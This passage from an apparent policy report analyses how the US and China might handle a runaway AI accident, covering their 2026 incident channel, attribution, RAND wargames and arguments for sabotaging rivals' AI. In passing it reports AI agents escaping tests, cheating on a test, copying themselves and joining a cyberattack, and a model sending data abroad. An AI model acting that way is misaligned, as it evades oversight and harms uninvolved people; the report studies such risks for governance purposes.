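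The United States would also have been exposed differently, because many American start-ups run Chinese models on their own servers. If the fault lay in a published model, the United States might have thousands of copies to check, and shutting down the developer's computers in Beijing wouldn't stop any of them. But American officials could start examining the model without China's help, because anyone could download its weights. CAISI used the downloadable weights of GLM-5.2 to finish its assessment about three weeks after the model came out.

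They couldn't do that with a Chinese company's unreleased model, and an unreleased model drove OpenAI's accident. They would need the company's engineers to explain what the system was and how it behaved, while Congress was calling for sanctions on the company.

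## What have the United States and China said and agreed about AI accidents?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a direct line for AI incidents, which is the closest they have come to a joint plan for an AI accident. Each government described the line in a single sentence. The officials involved spent much of the year accusing each other of theft or fearmongering, so it isn't clear how much the agreement would matter in an emergency.

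### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent a wider group, including officials from the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry.

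That November the two presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement is important, but it covers only one military decision. It doesn't require either country to warn the other about anything, and it wouldn't apply to a company's model that had escaped the company's control.

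The official talks then seem to have lapsed, because in January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival. The newsletter post *China US launch AI dialogue* also reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Neither was speaking for the government. But just before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, the official newspaper People's Daily listed AI safety with climate change as a challenge both countries shared.

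### From Beijing to New York

After the May summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at first, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed it in informal remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds that they meant different things by "stability", with Washington promoting business deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

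Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI must stay under human control, and he has repeated that message since. Asia Times reported that China also used the conference to form AI partnerships with 28 countries.

The United States proposed a warning system on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, and Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty.

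Bessent didn't explain how the system would work. Two weeks later he said the talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists or criminals who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. Stanciuc notes that the Chinese side listed AI among the subjects but didn't mention the proposal. Within a week, China had agreed to a channel. In May, the White House had been the side that held back. So when either government's summary of a meeting leaves out a proposal, that is poor evidence that the government refused it. Officials may only have been waiting for approval.

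### How do the two official texts differ?

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own on Saturday. The American account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's passage on AI is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

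| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" them |
| Purpose | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

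"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which may not exist yet. An official who wanted an excuse for not reporting an accident could claim that the system involved was not a superintelligence.

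The other differences in that passage are small. In both texts, the governments agreed "to establish" the channel, and neither government claimed that it already existed.

The texts also differ on the basis for the relationship, and this difference may matter more. In May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list in September has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, explained in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that respect includes respecting sovereignty, each country's social system and its "core interests". In November Bessent used a third version, "balance and reciprocity".

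If an American model were running on servers in Shenzhen and American engineers wanted to examine the servers, a Chinese official could cite Wang's definition as a reason to refuse. The official might well refuse without it, but the definition would make the refusal easier to justify.

The Chinese government also ties the AI talks to the overall relationship. On 28 September Guo called them "integral to the vision" of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This may be a strong endorsement, but if the talks are part of good relations, Beijing could suspend them when relations worsen, for example after an American arms sale to Taiwan. Guo also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, which leaves the bilateral talks a smaller role.

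### What does the channel commit each side to?

The United States and China have said and agreed very little about AI accidents so far. They have promised to create a means of communication, but the published text doesn't require them to use it, set a deadline for warnings or list what a warning should include. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents did require each side to notify the other immediately of certain incidents.

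Even the notification procedure was still only an American idea after the summit. On 3 October, a week after the announcements, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Most likely, the presidents had approved a channel in principle and left everything else for later.

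Neither text names an office to run it. The negotiators, Bessent and He, are economic officials who would not normally be in charge of shutting down a runaway system. Their involvement helps because both have direct access to their presidents and meet often, but it also means that the same people handle AI warnings and tariffs. A Chinese official who receives an American warning during a tariff dispute might wonder whether it is a bargaining move.

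According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI accident that reached military networks could fall under either arrangement or both, so duty officers would need to know beforehand which line to use.

Berkowitz points out that it is equally unclear what would trigger a warning. Bessent's test in New York was whether an incident amounted to a national security event, but that test does not appear in the September texts. Each government would presumably judge its own accidents, and the two could judge very differently. For example, an American company might find that its model has copied itself to a university in Wuhan and has so far done nothing there. American officials might treat this as a laboratory problem that the company can fix, while Chinese officials would certainly consider it a national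 security event if they found out.

The word "incident" could delay warnings in the same case, since the OECD reserves it for events that cause actual harm. Neither government has said that it uses that definition, but if both did, warnings might begin only after the system had caused harm. The nuclear notification convention avoids this problem by covering likely releases of radioactive material as well as actual ones.

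A government can pass on only what it knows, and companies run nearly all the systems in question. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the lack of private-sector involvement a serious gap (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent told The Axios Show that the American government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although it reserves the right to step in if a laboratory ignores safety concerns. If an American company kept quiet about an accident, Washington might not know about it.

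A line between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries. OpenAI's models also entered a government website in Australia, which would have received no warning through such a line.

### A warning isn't help

Neither text mentions assistance. A government that received a warning would not have to act on it, share its network logs, or provide help from its engineers or police. Nothing in the September texts forbids the recipient from exploiting what it learns.

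A warning can even make exploiting the accident more attractive. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that China's exposure was 600 rather than 20 was enough to make helping the better choice. Now suppose the Americans send convincing evidence that no copies have left the company, and Chinese officials cut the 10% to 2%. Average exposure falls from 78 to about 32, and exploiting the accident becomes the better choice again. If the Americans had instead reported copies on foreign servers, and Chinese officials had raised the 10% to 30%, average exposure would have been 194, and China would have had a strong reason to help.

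Warnings are still useful, because a country that knows about an accident elsewhere can protect its own banks and hospitals, and a government that wants to help can't begin until someone tells it what has happened. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, also quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the channel would be the first American-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises. In his view, the two countries need only recognise that they share certain weaknesses, without having to trust each other's strategy. He wants named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side can establish the facts and the other's intentions early.

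All three would be useful, and none of them would commit either country to containing the other's accident.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave his fullest account of the talks on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which was roughly the position in September.

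He said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The plan he described included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Testing could be the more valuable half of the dialogue. If American and Chinese evaluators already knew how the other side measured a model's ability to copy itself or hide from its operators, a warning about such a model would be easier to understand. But the evaluators would have to reveal some of what their countries' best models can do, which both governments have commercial and military reasons to keep secret.

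Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". An AI system that chose targets on its own within an operation already under way would violate the first version but might comply with the third.

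The Shenzhen understanding could make some accidents less likely, since a person would have to approve an attack that a faulty system recommended. It doesn't require either government to tell the other about a failure. AsiaOne's report of the interview has no news of the incident channel, although Bessent may not have been asked about it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

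### What were they saying about competition?

In June, before any of the talks about warnings, Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His position had changed little by November, when he returned from Shenzhen and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

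Trump agreed to the channel although he had called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese state-backed media had similarly dismissed a call for slower development by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi spoke about human control.

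On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless". Twelve days later Bessent and He were discussing how to warn each other about accidents.

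The other main dispute was over American export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen. Greer said that the New York talks excluded these controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them further, with new limits on advanced chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

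These disputes didn't stop the diplomacy. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi hugged briefly, and Trump praised their "very special relationship" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the disputes would probably affect how the two countries respond to an AI accident in at least two ways. American officials who believe that Beijing tolerates model copying would hesitate to send it technical details of an escaped American model, even if those details would help Chinese engineers find copies. And a country that can't buy the best chips has an extra reason to want a copy of a model that someone else has already used the computing power to train. In the payoff model, the first effect raises the cost of cooperating (c) and the second raises the gain from exploiting the accident (G).

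### Do the two countries really share a fear of losing control?

American think tanks disagree about whether to treat loss of control over AI as a concern the United States shares with China. People from the Institute for Security and Technology who travelled to Beijing came to see it that way, as does the Center for American Progress. *Promethean Rivalry*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats the American emphasis on shared risk as counterproductive.

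There is a fair amount of evidence that the two countries share a common cause. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Wang Yi told two American visitors that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Bessent believes that the power of Chinese companies' models has surprised China's leaders. Brown reports that on The Axios Show, Bessent described a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said that it had helped to change minds in Beijing. If he is right, China has started to see that it is at risk itself, and this matters more to its choices than any general concern for humanity. But this is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think, and he was promoting a proposal.

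Chinese leaders may also mean something different by control. When Xi spoke to Trump about working together on AI, he proposed to "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Wang's summary of what the presidents agreed used similar words. That wording covers harm by people who misuse AI, not accidents with no human culprit. Brown adds that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government. A party that worries about losing control of information could sincerely say that AI must remain under human control, yet have very little interest in an American model that escapes from a test.

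As for the CNAS view, stressing shared risk could backfire by making the United States look needy. Something like this happened when, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators explained the American request for AI talks by saying that Washington feared it was losing the race. If officials in Beijing believed that, they might demand something in return for cooperating, and CCTV's commentary channel had already set conditions for substantive talks in August.

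China doesn't appear to have received concessions in return, though. It agreed to the channel even though chip controls were not up for negotiation, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting after Washington had tightened them. This weakens the worry about leverage only moderately, because China gave up so little. A promise to set up a telephone line requires no inspections and no change to how any Chinese company works. The CNAS argument would face a harder test if the United States asked for something China found hard to accept, such as early notice of accidents at its military laboratories.

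Both views can be partly right. Chinese and American officials could share a real fear of losing control of AI, and American officials could still weaken their bargaining position by talking about it so eagerly. A quieter American approach might produce the same channel with fewer concessions.

### How well do peacetime statements predict behaviour in a crisis?

Friendly statements have been a poor guide to how states later behave. Trump praised China's handling of COVID-19 in February 2020 and blamed China for it within about six weeks, once Americans were dying in large numbers. Four days after signing the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, American officials authorised the CIA's plan to steal from the wreck of the Soviet submarine K-129. They probably meant what they signed, but they didn't think it applied to a sunken submarine.

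Hostile statements are also a poor guide to how a state would respond to a rival's accident. Reagan and Gorbachev denounced each other over Chernobyl in the same weeks that they backed new rules on nuclear accidents. Bessent's remark about dangerous Chinese models therefore doesn't show that he would ignore a call from Beijing.

Some of the contradictions arose because Bessent and Wang chose which of their beliefs to mention to suit their audiences, though both may have believed everything they said. Bessent used his warmest language about shared risk when addressing an organisation devoted to relations with China, and his toughest in a television interview ten days later. Wang was talking to the co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees and a New York Times columnist.

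Existing communication lines have sometimes failed when they were needed. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok write. The officials wanted to explain an accident, which is what the new channel is for, but nobody in Beijing would talk to them. The case was unusually hard because the bombing killed Chinese citizens and looked to many Chinese people like an attack, but an AI accident that shut down Chinese hospitals could be just as hard.

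The agreement could still influence behaviour a little. A government that has publicly promised a channel will look worse if it hides an accident that then spreads to the other country, and officials who want to send a warning can point to the promise when colleagues object. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders.

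For now the channel depends on Trump and Xi. It came out of their summits, and officials close to them negotiated it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". If an accident happened after either had left office, or after they had quarrelled, the officials on duty would need instructions that didn't rely on the leaders' friendship. A named office in each capital, with staff who had already exchanged a few routine messages, would be much better evidence of how the two countries would behave than another friendly meeting in Miami.

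## Would a government mistake the accident for an attack, or use force to stop it?

A warning over the incident channel would help only if the receiving government believed it. Suppose American AI agents had escaped into Chinese hospitals, and an American official called Beijing to say that nobody had sent them. Chinese officials would have to decide whether that was true while the agents were still breaking into computers. They might retaliate if they thought it was false. Even if they believed it, they might attack the American computers if they doubted that the Americans could stop the agents.

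### Why an accident can look like an attack

Attribution means working out who or what caused an event, and whether anyone intended it. After a hack, investigators look at where the traffic came from, which tools the intruders used, what they took and who would have wanted it. An escaped AI system could mislead investigators about all of these.

The traffic would come from the developer's own data centre or from hijacked servers, which governments also use. A system that had learned hacking from published accounts of past attacks might copy the methods of well-known state hacking groups. The attack could also be large enough to suggest a well-funded government, since about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. There would probably be no ransom note, which would make criminals look less likely and spies more likely.

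The motive would be the hardest part to guess. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, but an investigator at a Shanghai bank who found American software collecting passwords would think of several other explanations first, including an attack.

Some events are partly attack and partly accident. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, malware that struck Ukraine in 2017 and then spread to companies around the world. Similarly, if a military AI agent went beyond its orders, its government would have intended the operation but perhaps not most of the harm.

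A denial would be weak evidence of an accident, because guilty governments deny attacks almost as often as innocent ones. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the agents in their hospitals are there by accident. They expect Washington to deny an attack 99% of the time if it is innocent and 95% of the time if it is guilty. A denial then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 51%. If Washington also hands over working code for shutting the agents down, which officials would expect from 80% of innocent governments but only 20% of guilty ones, the probability rises to about 81%.

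An innocent government can also be wrong about who caused an incident. Until OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, an American diplomat could have sincerely told a foreign government that no American company was behind the break-in. Some governments have also lied about accidents for years, as the Soviet Union did about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, so their rivals have good reason to discount what they say.

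### How sure would a government need to be?

Officials can't always wait for proof. The table gives an invented example of how much a government would lose by choosing each response instead of the best one for what had really happened.

| Response | It was an accident | It was a single attack | It was an attack, with more to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the other country | 0 | 100 | 600 |
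| Protect itself and wait | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Retaliate | 300 | 0 | 0 |

If officials believe that any attack is over, their best choice is to cooperate when the probability that the incident was deliberate is below 50%, wait when it is between 50% and 83%, and retaliate when it is higher. If they believe an attacker would strike again, those thresholds fall to 14% and 45%. A government that was 60% sure of an attack would therefore wait if it thought the attack was over and retaliate if it expected another, on the same evidence about who was responsible.

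This is worrying for accidents that involve loss of control, because a system that is still spreading looks very much like an attacker that will strike again.

Better defences would give officials more time. If good backups cut the loss from waiting to 20 after an accident and 100 after the start of a longer attack, retaliation becomes the best choice only above a 74% probability of intent, instead of 45%. That makes a mistaken war less likely. But backups may also make the government slower to help, because waiting would do less harm and the government would stop cooperating at a 4% probability of intent instead of 14%.

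### What did players do in RAND's exercises?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how Americans responded to this problem in a game. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had called the meeting. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

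Fifty people played, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while the third group's 12 players included one current or former official and nine junior analysts.

In the first half of the game, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread across the world's networks and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to do.

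Before that revelation, the players in every run argued about who had done it and whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States needed a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

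The players thought these responses were incompatible, since it would be very hard to mobilise forces against China around Taiwan while asking its engineers for close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive responses, much as in the table above.

They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start all of these in the first few hours without accusing anyone.

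Once players in all four runs knew that AI agents were responsible, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wished for a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate a response. They also wanted ways to trace the agents to an owner and to tell whether the attack was an accident.

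The players were still very worried that China or other states would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter them. This is understandable, but Beijing could see warships sent to deter China as an American attempt to exploit the crisis, particularly if China's own networks were failing at the time.

### What can a game show?

Smith and colleagues recommend games for exploring problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. RAND's games are good evidence that experienced people would want to know who was responsible before almost anything else, and would feel they had no plan. Four runs can't show how often a real government would cooperate, especially since RAND made small changes to the scenario along the way and invited many players because they worked on AI or were interested in it.

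Nobody played the Chinese government, so nobody could refuse the Americans' request for help or make the same accusations in return. The agents' country of origin was also unknown. If the players had learned that the agents came from a Chinese company, they would have needed China's help while being furious with it, and some might have kept believing it was an attack.

The game's players also had better information than a real government might, because a briefer told them for certain that AI agents were responsible. The public learned the truth about the Hugging Face attack almost as quickly, eight days after it ended, but only because OpenAI admitted it. If a company stayed silent, outside observers might spend months only 60% sure that AI agents were responsible.

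### The chatbot and the cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces came close to acting on a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report had circulated within the military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

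*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the episode, citing four people familiar with it. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then wrote up this conclusion, again with help from AI, in the military's standard report format, which other officers were used to trusting.

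Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

In the opinion of one anonymous source, the episode "almost started a war", though a boarding might have ended with an embarrassed apology. But if sailors had died, Chinese leaders would have faced an armed American attack on a Chinese ship, based on a false charge. The true explanation, that a chatbot had misread the cargo, would have sounded like a feeble excuse.

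Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. No AI had escaped in the incident Biddle describes, unlike in the accidents that worry researchers most. But the same weakness could make an escape much more dangerous, because an analyst tracing a wave of intrusions by an escaped AI could ask a chatbot who was behind them and get a polished report that wrongly blamed Beijing. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

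Officials caught the mistake about the ship because somebody rechecked the original evidence. They would have less time to do that while hospitals were losing power, and the evidence would be millions of lines of network logs instead of one ship's cargo.

The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么* (Huxiu, 2026) treats the near miss as the direct cause of the incident channel, because American and Chinese officials met two days after CNN's report. It acknowledges that neither government has connected the near miss to the channel. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the ship claimed not to know about it, perhaps only because the ministry didn't want a quarrel just before a summit.

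### The case for threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

So far the danger has been that a government misunderstands an accident. A government that understands it perfectly well may also use force. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out the best-known argument for expecting this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

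1. A state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could threaten its rivals' survival.
2. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger every country.
3. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever of these they expect.
4. They could do so fairly easily, with anything from a covert cyberattack on the training process to a missile strike on a data centre.
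5. Since every state knows this, each will hesitate to make an aggressive bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The first premise is open to doubt. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country which built human-level AI wouldn't automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. But that argument doesn't affect the second premise, because a runaway system could wreck another country's power grid without making anyone more powerful.

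The second premise also makes the argument relevant to accidents, because a government that completely trusted its rival's intentions could still want to sabotage the rival's project if it thought the engineers were careless.

The third premise needs more support, though, because a reason to stop something dangerous isn't necessarily a reason to use force. A government that fears an accident could offer to help with testing or safeguards, which would be pointless if it feared a successful bid for dominance.

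The fourth premise is much more plausible before an escape than after one. Destroying a data centre could delay a training run by months, which matters a great deal in a race. If the system has already copied itself elsewhere, destroying the original computers leaves the copies running.

Threats can't deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. But governments choose how closely to supervise their AI companies, and the threat of sabotage might make them stricter. It might equally make them move the riskiest work somewhere that foreign spies and missiles can't reach.

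### Can rivals see enough, and can they stop at sabotage?

To make the threat credible, a government must know roughly what its rival is building. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show which model is running inside, how capable it is or whether it is obeying its operators. OpenAI missed signs that its own agents were breaking out of their tests, even though it had the logs. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information. CNAS also warns that human-level AI may not arrive in a single event, and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. If so, there might be no clear moment for a threat to take effect. Kreps and colleagues consider whether the ambiguous period before such AI exists could be the most dangerous of all.

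Defenders of the strategy can reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information. A project on this scale involves thousands of employees, huge purchases of chips and a great deal of electricity. Spies could recruit some of the employees or hack their computers. The two governments could also let each other verify certain facts.

This reply is reasonable for large projects in general but weaker for loss of control, where a spy would need to learn within hours what the developer's own staff might not have noticed. With poor information, a government might also miss a real escape, or bomb a data centre on evidence as weak as the report about the cargo ship.

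Escalation is a more serious worry, because the most likely targets belong to countries with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments start with less aggressive measures, such as quietly corrupting a training run, long before they consider a missile strike. They also suggest making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

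Remote data centres would help, but covert sabotage would make an accident harder to diagnose because it is meant to look like a malfunction. Engineers already struggling with a misbehaving system would be unable to tell which faults came from the system and which from a foreign intelligence service. Sabotage could even cause the accident if it also damaged the safeguards. Once the engineers found a foreign intruder in their network, they might conclude that the intruder had been responsible from the beginning.

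### Did American officials threaten to bomb Chinese data centres?

Late in the summer of 2026, the American government could appear to be considering this kind of attack. *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*, an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, warned that unnamed "US officials" were talking about extreme measures, including military action, to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence first.

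The likely source is Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS. He wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August, and presented similar ideas at an online event. There he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify measures like state-backed espionage and strikes on Chinese data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), published by the same OECD monitor days after its first summary, attributes the proposal to a think tank.

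Even that title goes further than the report's summary, which recommends running an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Some news coverage was more careful about his job. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, made clear that he had left government.

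The reports also made his purpose unclear. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* said the measures were meant to keep the technology from getting out of control. The CNAS summary instead discusses stopping China from developing the technology, and recommends preparing to steal it if China develops it first. Those are a competitor's aims, since an American government that feared an accident would have much less reason to want a copy.

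SETN reported a furious response from Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper. He warned that if the United States struck Chinese data centres, China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland, not just within the Asia-Pacific. Like the think-tank researcher he was answering, Hu doesn't speak for his government and can't order a strike.

Stokes's proposal for agencies to prepare is weak evidence that Washington had decided to use force, and even weaker evidence that it would do so after an accident. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China in the same list. The proposal still matters, because governments sometimes adopt ideas from think tanks, and Chinese officials who read only the summary about "US officials" might prepare for a threat that no serving official had made.

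### Acting alone in a shared emergency

By the end of RAND's game, some players had no quarrel with China but still wanted to use weapons against the rogue AI. In all four runs, players looked for ways to attack it, ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. If the data centre were in China, Chinese leaders would regard using such a weapon as an attack on their country, whatever the Americans intended.

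A government can recognise that an accident endangers everyone and still use force on its own to stop it. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI system in Guizhou, and American intelligence believes the system will reach the outside world within hours. The president isn't seeking any advantage. American officials call Beijing, where someone tells them that everything is fine. They don't believe it, and they launch a cyberattack to cut the data centre's power. The United States is then trying to stop the accident without exploiting it or working with China.

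High exposure usually favours helping, but it also makes attacking alone more tempting. The choice depends on how likely the other government is to cooperate. Suppose joint action would raise the chance of containment by 30 percentage points, but there is only a 50% chance that China will agree to it. Asking for cooperation then adds 15 points on average. Attacking alone adds 25 points but carries a 2% chance of a war in which the United States would lose 10,000, an average loss of 200. The attack is the better choice only if the American loss from failed containment is above 2,000.

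If the chance of Chinese agreement is 80%, cooperation adds 24 points, and the attack makes sense only if the accident's harm would exceed 20,000, twice the harm of the war. Under these assumptions, a modest increase in trust rules out force for all but the very worst accidents.

An attack on a data centre is most useful while the only copies of the AI system are inside it, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. Once copies have spread to several countries and nobody doubts the danger, there is no single place to attack. Leaders who believed in striking would therefore feel pressure to do it early, based on the judgment of a few analysts.

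Meanwhile, the engineers in Guizhou might have been twenty minutes from shutting the system down. A sudden power cut could disable the monitoring they were relying on, and their superiors in Beijing would see an American cyberattack during what they had thought was an accident.

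## Would the state in trouble disclose the accident and accept help?

If Chinese officials had called Washington as soon as the system in Guizhou misbehaved and sent some evidence, the Americans might have left the power on. But a government in that position has several reasons to keep quiet, and the hardest to remove is probably its expectation that the rival would exploit whatever it learned.

### How hiding an accident makes exploitation more likely

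Suppose a government hides an accident because it expects a rival to take advantage. The rival finds out days later, from its own networks or from a leak. By then the system has made more copies of itself, and the rival's officials doubt whatever the government says next. They are less able and less willing to help, so they are more likely to exploit the accident, as the government had feared. Both sides will remember this when the next accident happens.

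The payoff model gives a similar result. In the earlier worked example, a rival did better by helping than by exploiting the accident once its exposure passed 56, provided its help raised the chance of containment by 15 percentage points. If the rival finds out late and its help adds only 5 points, the threshold rises to about 93. A rival with an exposure of 70 would therefore help if it heard early but exploit the accident if it heard late.

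Whether the state of origin should disclose the accident depends partly on how likely its rival is to help. Suppose the state would lose 100 if containment failed and would lose 5, in customers and secrets, by admitting the accident. A helpful rival would raise the chance of containment by 15 percentage points, and a rival that exploited the accident would lower it by 10. If the accident would otherwise certainly stay secret, disclosing it is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 60% likely to help.

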